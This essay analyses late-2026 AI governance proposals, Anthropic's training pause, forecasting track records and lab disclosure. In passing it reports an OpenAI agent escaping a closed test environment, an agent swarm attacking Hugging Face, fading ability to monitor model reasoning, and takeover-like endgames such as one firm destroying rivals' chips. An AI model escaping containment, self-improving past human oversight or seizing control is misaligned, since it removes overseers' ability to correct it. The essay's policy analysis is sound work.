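Former lab employees do not agree on a policy. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win an AI race with China. He argued that the labs' security was too weak to keep their secrets from China, and that the government would end up running a national AGI project. He wanted the United States to have a lead of a year or two so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on alignment. He favored offering China a deal only from a position of clear strength.

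In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project assumes nearly the opposite, that the winner of the race is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. It also thinks winning would be dangerous even if the winner's AI were aligned, because for some months one person or a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The project's best guess is that the heads of the leading labs understand this and carry on anyway, perhaps because each sees himself as a lesser evil than his rivals.

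In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what companies are doing and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear deterrence, each side can punish the other for cheating, in this case by destroying the chips that run its AI.

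The economy would still grow during the delay. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader quotes a footnote in which the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, even though governments severely limit both AI progress and robot production. That would require growth of about 70% a year for ten years.

Publishing the research weakens the motive to race, since nobody can keep a discovery to themselves. But it also gives any secret project the best algorithms. A cheater would then need mainly chips and electricity, so the plan depends heavily on governments knowing where the chips are. The threat to destroy a data centre is of little use against a hidden one, and a country that wrongly suspected cheating might attack an honest partner.

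Another reader, Csaba Tóth, finds the politics harder to believe than the technology. He says the story depends on presidential candidates accepting by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. He also asks why a government that believed this would leave AI in private hands, which brings him close to Aschenbrenner's national project. The authors put the odds for Plan A at 5–20%, which suggests that they also doubt the politics, but they recommend it because they think the alternatives are worse.

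Some critics of the labs want to ban recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demanded such a ban outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke at the protest.

### Amodei's move from disclosure to control

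Until 2026 Amodei mostly asked for chip export controls and for transparency laws to reveal risks. He feared that detailed rules written too early would burden companies and still miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. This evidence was meant to help legislators decide later what to regulate.

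Amodei decided that this point had come after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed the cybersecurity world. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four dangers:

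- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. He wanted this power limited to those four dangers to prevent political abuse. He added that much tougher rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

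In the same essay, Amodei also suggests insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. He wants medical regulation to move faster. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, and he expects AI to produce more good candidates than that system can handle.

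The June plan mainly covered the release of models. But in the scenario that *AI 2027* had already described, OpenBrain keeps its strongest models inside the company and uses them for research, so a regulator that can only block releases would barely slow it down.

In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps, which could overlap. Companies would host embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a pace of development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors may break the law. Amodei said that pacing development would not stop training or technical progress.

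Part 2, published on 30 November, turns this into a legislative outline with five principles. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. The reason, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, is that an internal model can misbehave or be stolen as easily as a released one. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do at large banks. The law would also require a waiting period before companies use new models in AI research. Finally, an agency could block training or deployment when a model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

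Parekh points out that the testing and blocking powers together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an immediate danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested giving the job to an existing federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

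Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. He prefers capability thresholds because a company can get past them by making its models safer, whereas a cap on computing offers no such reward. But a cap is much easier to check, because inspectors can count chips instead of judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, as Hubinger's remarks in September implied, an honest regulator would eventually have to refuse every application, despite enormous pressure to approve them.

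Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Both conditions would make the law more costly for Anthropic.

Their chances in Washington were uncertain. Parekh notes that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. But any federal bill would still need the signature of the president, who had signed an order to curtail state AI laws.

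### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its *weights*, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

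Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads, were following. Johnson reports that embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture had also begun work.

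Anthropic is also trying a short version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security researchers can use the model immediately, and that Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

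Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay slows Anthropic down. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could check more reliably by comparing what the company had planned to do with the chips involved before the announcement with what it did with them afterwards.

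Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently did not see the announcement as a serious loss. The delay may still help safety, but the rise in share price weakens the case for treating the delay as a sacrifice.

OpenAI had also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic says it acted before anything had gone wrong. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

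### How much time would a waiting period add?

Amodei wants the legal waiting period to start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency to be free to lengthen it substantially. The waiting period is meant to prevent what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which an AI builds its successor and the successor builds another, without human involvement or understanding. He doesn't want to ban every use of AI in research, since companies have used it for years on routine jobs such as filtering data.

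Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much delay Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If all progress stops during each wait, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this estimate generous, because six generations may be too many. On the same assumptions, the legal waiting period would add 360 to 540 days.

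Progress would continue during the wait, however, because researchers could still use the previous model. Suppose research would be *g* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken *w/g* days with the new model, so it loses *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days. For example, if the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven days in a 14-day wait.

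| Length of each wait | Delay over six generations if research stops | If each new model would double research speed | If each new model would make research 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 84 days | 42 days | 14 days |
| 60 days (proposed law, low end) | 360 days | 180 days | 60 days |
| 90 days (proposed law, high end) | 540 days | 270 days | 90 days |

These figures apply only if every generation triggers the rule and the company would otherwise have started using the model immediately. If the company would have spent part of that time on safety tests anyway, the rule adds less delay.

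Anthropic's rule would add far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain. With 90-day waits, the proposed law would add about a year if each new model would triple the speed of research. With 60-day waits, it would add that much only if research almost stopped. If the speedups are smaller, the rest of the time would have to come from the capability thresholds or a longer wait set by the agency.

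A waiting period restricts a company more as development speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to the development time of a model that takes six months to build, and nearly half to that of a model that takes one month. If a company must wait 60 days before using each model to help build the next, there can be at most six rounds of self-improvement a year. The maximum is four with a 90-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. The 60-day and 90-day waits would therefore soon constrain an intelligence explosion, while a 14-day wait would do much less to stop it.

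The proposed law's weak point is that it would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates its model almost continuously, and a real company could do the same in steps too small to trigger the law. The agency would have to measure how much a model had improved since the last waiting period, not just since the last update.

The other difficulty is that Chinese companies could catch up during the legal waiting period. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a 12 to 18 month delay would erase that lead, while a delay of two or three months would still leave the American companies ahead.

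Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. His answer is convincing for a short delay but much less so for the year or two he would like. A longer delay probably needs something closer to Plan A, with China in the agreement.

### OpenAI's limits without numbers

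OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Its first principle is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second principle is that a company should have to show it has sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold.

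OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next word as someone choosing between four equally likely options. For example, a model that gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a perplexity of 4 over the two, because the geometric mean of the probabilities is 1/4.

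A shared perplexity score would make companies easier to compare, provided they all tested their models on the same unseen text. But a company can make an AI system more capable without changing the underlying model's perplexity, by giving it better tools, running more copies or letting it think for longer. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face was dangerous partly because its agents worked together, which a text-prediction score would not measure.

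The post's idea for the first threshold is more promising. Constantin reports that this threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which concerns safety directly. It might also apply very soon, since Pachocki had written in September that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. The post doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough, who would check, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway.

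Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In September, Altman had also asked the UN Security Council for countries to adopt common standards. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but without a numerical limit or an inspector, nobody outside the company could tell if it broke that promise.

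The table puts the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Who enforces it | How others could check | Cost to the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Rivals' access to American AI secrets | The approach of AGI | US government | Not central to the plan | None obvious; his fund invests in AGI |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release of dangerous models | Failed tests in four areas | US government | Outside testers | Possible loss of a product |
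| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Speed of AI progress and robot production | A US–China deal in 2029 | Both governments, each able to destroy the other's AI chips | Public research and a verification scheme | Little for the authors; companies lose their secrets and their lead |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Training, internal use and release | New frontier models; capabilities ahead of safeguards | A federal agency | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Waits and possible refusals, shared with competitors |
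| Anthropic's own steps, November 2026 | Its next training run, releases and use of new models in research | Its own judgement; 14 days after training | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Six weeks or more, and over 100 staff moved |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | How far AI exceeds people | Thresholds not yet set | Nobody named | Perplexity scores | None until someone sets a limit |

Kokotajlo's team has the most demanding plan and the least to lose from it. Readers therefore have reason to be a little wary of how readily the team would make companies give up their secrets, just as they have reason to be wary of the rules Amodei favours.

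### Can a company be trusted to police itself?

Karpf objected in September that Amodei's evaluators would be too weak to control Anthropic. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff they work beside will eventually apply to join the company. If the AI industry's investors pay the evaluators as much as Anthropic pays its staff, he argues, they are hardly independent. He says bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to punish, whereas Amodei's scheme reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also thinks that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, and that regulators could do more with the powers they already have.

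The November essay answers part of this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's demand for "rigorous, mandatory testing", and the law he outlines would let the government block a model. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was already an unfair description of the June proposal, which included a similar power over releases. But it describes the arrangements of late 2026 rather well. Evaluators were inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If evaluators were compulsory, they would no longer depend on an invitation, but they could still leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

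The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a broader criticism of Anthropic. Its statement of 18 November calls the company "not a safe AI company" and says it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also point to Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, with signatories ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster.

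In an essay twelve days later, Amodei answers the charge of racing. He says his "Race to the Top" means adopting good practices and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

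Mowshowitz replies that other companies copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices, and that even its best practices are still far from adequate. He also cites a footnote in which Amodei concedes that a company can lead others to improve their practices without being ahead in the race. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

Anthropic defends dropping its commitments with Amodei's January argument that its rivals would carry on without it. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is weaker than a commitment to pause under stated conditions, because only Anthropic can say what it believes. The six-week delay shows that it will give up some time without waiting for its competitors, though apparently not much, since its 14 days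 are far fewer than the 60 to 90 it wants from everyone.

### Should a company stop on its own?

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what others do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to about 50 km/h, but after the November essay he raised that figure to 85.

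Supporters call this policy SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The debate over it does not divide former insiders from executives. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argued against SURA that autumn, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended it.

Roger Dearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, defends Anthropic's position with a hypothetical calculation. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and 60% when someone else does, then it would fall by 20 percentage points if Anthropic stopped and the others carried on.

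This leaves out the "raise awareness" half of the policy. If a leading company shut down its research because it feared for humanity, governments might act. Suppose they adopted something like Plan A, which Kokotajlo thinks would leave about a 15% chance of catastrophe and so an 85% chance of a good outcome. Stopping would be better if the probability *p* that it triggers such a plan satisfies 0.60 + 0.25*p* > 0.80, which means *p* must be above 80%, and no single company could count on a probability that high.

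Whether Anthropic should stop or continue depends almost entirely on how much safer it is than its competitors. If its involvement raises the chance of a good outcome only from 60% to 65%, stopping is the better choice whenever *p* is above 20%. Amodei's case for continuing therefore depends on Anthropic being much safer than the others, which the people who signed the November statement deny.

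## Whose forecasts can be checked, and what do they leave out?

Former lab employees make it much easier than serving executives do for others to catch their mistakes, but the executives control most of the evidence that would settle the argument. Candour here means making claims that events could contradict, giving probabilities, admitting errors, disclosing interests and disclosing the relevant evidence. Kokotajlo's team does better than Amodei and Altman on the first three. Only the companies have much evidence to disclose, and in November 2026 OpenAI published figures that nobody outside the company could have produced.

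### Checkable claims

Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often vague, and say they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. The table compares two of their claims with one from Altman and one from Amodei.

| Claim | What would make it wrong | When people can tell |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: in mid-2025, the best AI agents cost hundreds of dollars a month | The best agents sell for far less, or far more | 2025, from price lists |
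| *AI 2027*: the leading company's next big model takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4 | No company trains a model on that scale by early 2026 | 2026, but only if companies disclose the figure or outsiders can estimate it |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity*: 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world | Strictly, nothing; in spirit, no such robot by the end of 2027 | January 2028 |
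| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*: powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Ten years after powerful AI arrives, medicine has advanced at something like its old pace | The late 2030s, if powerful AI arrives in 2027 |

The first claim is easy to check but needed little foresight, because OpenAI had been selling a $200-a-month subscription since December 2024. The second is bolder and harder to check. Many of the most important numbers in *AI 2027* are also hard to check, because they describe how fast research goes inside a company. Outsiders had no detailed independent measurement of that speed until METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026.

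Altman wrote only that 2027 "may" bring robots, so he would not be wrong if none arrived. His forecast that AI would "likely" produce novel insights in 2026 was riskier, and it came true. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes Ethan Mollick, a commentator on AI, who credited both Altman and Amodei with "very bold, very testable predictions". That description fits some of their predictions, but Amodei's main claim about biology would take a long time to test, and people would first have to agree on when powerful AI arrived and what counts as a year of progress. His narrower forecast, that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, would be much easier to judge.

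### Probabilities

Anyone can score a probability forecast once the outcome is known, although a single event can't prove it wrong. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Lifland and colleagues give individual probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If it does, the most confident of them will score (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12, and the least confident about 0.42. If it doesn't, those scores will be reversed.

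The team probably has one very bad score already. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup that the team later inferred from METR's figures. If that inference is right, the model scores at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible score. The team reported this failure near the top of the post in which it moved its dates forward.

Among the executives, Legg has published a probability for a definite milestone and date. Amodei gave one on a podcast, but in his essays he mostly writes "could" and "as early as". Altman's posts contain no probabilities. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that a good future "is not guaranteed", and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes the company as "clear-eyed about the risks". Someone could write either phrase whether they put the chance of disaster at 1% or 50%.

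Giving no numbers can be reasonable. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous critic titotal declines to offer his own dates because he thinks precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. He recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland answers with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. The student relies on a forecast either by ignoring AGI, which assumes it is far away, or by avoiding every long commitment, which assumes it may be close. Stating the forecast at least makes it possible to correct. Lifland's point applies more strongly to Altman than to the student, since Altman's company is committing enormous sums based on whatever he expects.

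### Admitted errors

The best-documented mistake in any of these forecasts is in the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The computational physicist titotal reviewed its code in June 2025. The model estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding job at a leading lab faster and more cheaply than the best engineer there. One of its two methods took METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can handle, and extended it from 15 minutes to a threshold Lifland set at ten years.

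In roughly 40% of the simulated futures, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so all later doublings, however many, had to fit into

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029 no matter where it starts. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. Making up that difference would take about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. Yet the median date moved only to 2035, and the most likely date stayed in 2026.

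*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published late in 2025, explains how a horizon could be infinite. The horizon measures tasks by how long people take, so an AI that could do every task people can do, of any length, would have an infinite horizon by definition. Reaching an infinite horizon with a finite amount of computing and research would require the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

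The authors add that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. These are decent arguments that growth will speed up eventually, but they don't show that it was already speeding up in 2025, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 3% less. Lifland had conceded in an earlier reply that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

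titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same data. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. He also found that a graph the team had promoted on social media did not match the curve in its simulations, and the team apologised for that. One of the team's arguments for accelerating growth, about companies releasing models sooner after training them, actually pointed the other way if it pointed anywhere. The team dropped it.

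The code also had a bug in how it calculated the speedup from AI research, and fixing it moved the median nine months later. After the team fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few smaller fixes of its own, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500. It had first replied that the criticisms would not significantly move its overall median, but Lifland later added a note that they plausibly would.

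A correction of 27 months is very large for a forecast of an event a little over two years away. The forecast that readers saw in April 2025 was far more precise than the work could support. The date could still have been right, and in November 2026 the team again forecast 2027, based on different evidence.

Other readers thought titotal had overreached. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed the critique but thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the technical work but finds titotal much too confident in the philosophical conclusions he draws from it. In the comments on the critique, one reader suggested that AI 2027's authors had reached their views by other routes and used the model to check that those views weren't absurd. That seems a fairer description of the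 model than "forecast", though most visitors to the website would not have seen it that way.

titotal could find these errors because the team had published its method and code and was offering money for mistakes. No executive has given critics the same opening. If the date that Anthropic gave the White House in March 2025 rested on a mistake worth 27 months, nobody outside the company could have found it, because Anthropic gave a date without a model.

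The executives have changed their positions in public and sometimes explained why. When Amodei came to support slowing AI development, he named the two new developments that had convinced him. It is easier to say that new events changed your mind than to say that your earlier forecast was badly made. The AI Futures Project has given both explanations for changes in its own forecasts.

### Does vivid detail make a scenario seem likelier?

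A plausible cause probably does make a forecast seem more likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

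*AI 2027* explains throughout why one event leads to another. If a story has ten main turns, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though each turn will feel likely to a reader. titotal suspects that *AI 2027* spread because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

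AI 2027 warned on its front page that it depicted "one of many possible futures" and called its undertaking "an impossible task", comparable to predicting a third world war. It justified the attempt by noting that armies play out a war over Taiwan without expecting a real one to unfold the same way. It also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, and titotal wrote one called "Slopworld", though he doesn't present it as a forecast. Reading several different scenarios is probably the best way to avoid being swayed too much by any one of them.

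The title of *AI 2027* was a bigger problem than the detail. As titotal noted in June 2025, none of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast. A note explaining this appeared on the front page only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication and long after most of the attention had passed. Lifland was also slow to add a disclaimer to the timelines model saying how much it relied on judgement. He worried that people unused to this kind of forecasting would conclude the model was useless, and he admitted this might be motivated reasoning.

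Vagueness also makes a forecast seem more believable than it is, and Altman benefits from this. *The Gentle Singularity* doesn't describe a government having to decide whether to trust a model, so readers have no such scene to find implausible.

### Disclosed interests

Altman's interest in the subject is clear from *The Gentle Singularity*, where he writes that OpenAI is, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company", but he doesn't discuss how running such a company might affect his forecast. The newsletter article that quotes Mollick describes the post as persuasion, timed to answer both Amodei's warnings about job losses and public doubts about AI, which only 17% of Americans viewed positively, compared with 56% of experts. Amodei is more forthcoming. He acknowledges that readers may suspect him of propaganda, and he includes AI companies in his list of dangerous actors.

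Kokotajlo and colleagues mention his time at OpenAI in the third sentence of their introduction, as one of the sources of the forecast. They have interests too, though smaller ones. Their nonprofit became famous for a story about 2027, so it gets more attention when its forecast for that year looks likely. It still moved its dates later during 2025, which is some evidence that its interests weren't deciding its forecasts.

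### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released measurements that leading companies normally keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well the company's models predict computer code, as measured by perplexity. Eight days later OpenAI suggested using the same measure for capability limits. Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that agreeing on shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this.

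The scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure of the next piece of code as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

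*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of the models OpenAI had released. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki also uses the scores to make a forecast: he expects further transformative capabilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, that would take five or six months at the 2026 rate, or roughly three years or more at the old one. Outsiders could check when models reach those scores if OpenAI keeps publishing them, but it would be harder to check whether the capabilities are "transformative", because he doesn't define the term. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities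 would appear at which score.

The measure also misses large gains in capability. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering, and the score captures neither.

The sevenfold acceleration also calls for some caution. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may come from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI built the test set from its own code, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement.

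Even so, people who often criticise OpenAI were grateful. Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Kokotajlo thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz asked Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, even if differences in how companies split up text made the scores hard to compare at first.

OpenAI chose what to disclose, and a graph of rapidly improving models also serves as advertising. But the disclosure revealed something to competitors, and it provided evidence that former insiders could not have obtained otherwise.

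### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic instead gave one outside group, METR, far more access but then limited what it could publish. METR agreed to let the company redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. The findings depended heavily on redacted information, and METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

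Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason on safety grounds, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. But a company would also want to hide that information for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to a given redaction.

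METR's earlier work shows why access to the evidence matters. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, given the small sample, the survey's framing and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for that review, METR had seen a version containing five passages that were missing from the public one. A reader with only the public version could have spotted the weak survey, but could not have known whether those passages made up for it.

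Former insiders can speak freely about Anthropic's pace but, like that reader, they have to infer it. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, describes working from heavily redacted evidence as "reading the tea leaves". titotal had used the same image to explain why he wouldn't make a forecast. Kokotajlo's inside knowledge is of OpenAI, and by late 2026 it was more than two years old.

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An executive who has seen all of that evidence may therefore be less sure than his position suggests.

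### Public and private statements

Anthropic's public and private claims can be compared unusually directly in its August 2026 risk report, because METR read both versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

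The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it stated flatly that the company was below a threshold when the estimate was uncertain and close to that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

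The missing detail probably affected outside forecasts too. In the same month, the AI Futures Project published the model that assigned such a low probability to the November speedup. Anthropic's factor and the team's may not measure quite the same thing, since the team counted only the speedup due to AI. Still, the team would surely have reconsidered if it had seen a figure just below two, with an admission that the true value might be higher.

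Less is on record from Altman. In October 2026 he told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The phrase recalls an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which the first people to build a safe superintelligence use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

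Altman, however, has publicly warned against concentrated power, and a firm able to destroy its competitors' chips would be an extreme case of it. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August he told the podcaster David Senra he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. OpenAI had also written in *Built for broad benefit* that the safer future is one with widely distributed power.

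Altman discussed with his staff a far more violent way for the race to end than anything in *The Gentle Singularity* or *Our principles*. He may have raised the proposal in order to reject it, so the difference between the two sets of remarks doesn't show that he believes one thing and says another. *AI 2040*, by contrast, describes in public how governments might destroy each other's chips, and gives odds on its plan being adopted.

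## What can stop someone at an AI company from publishing what they expect?

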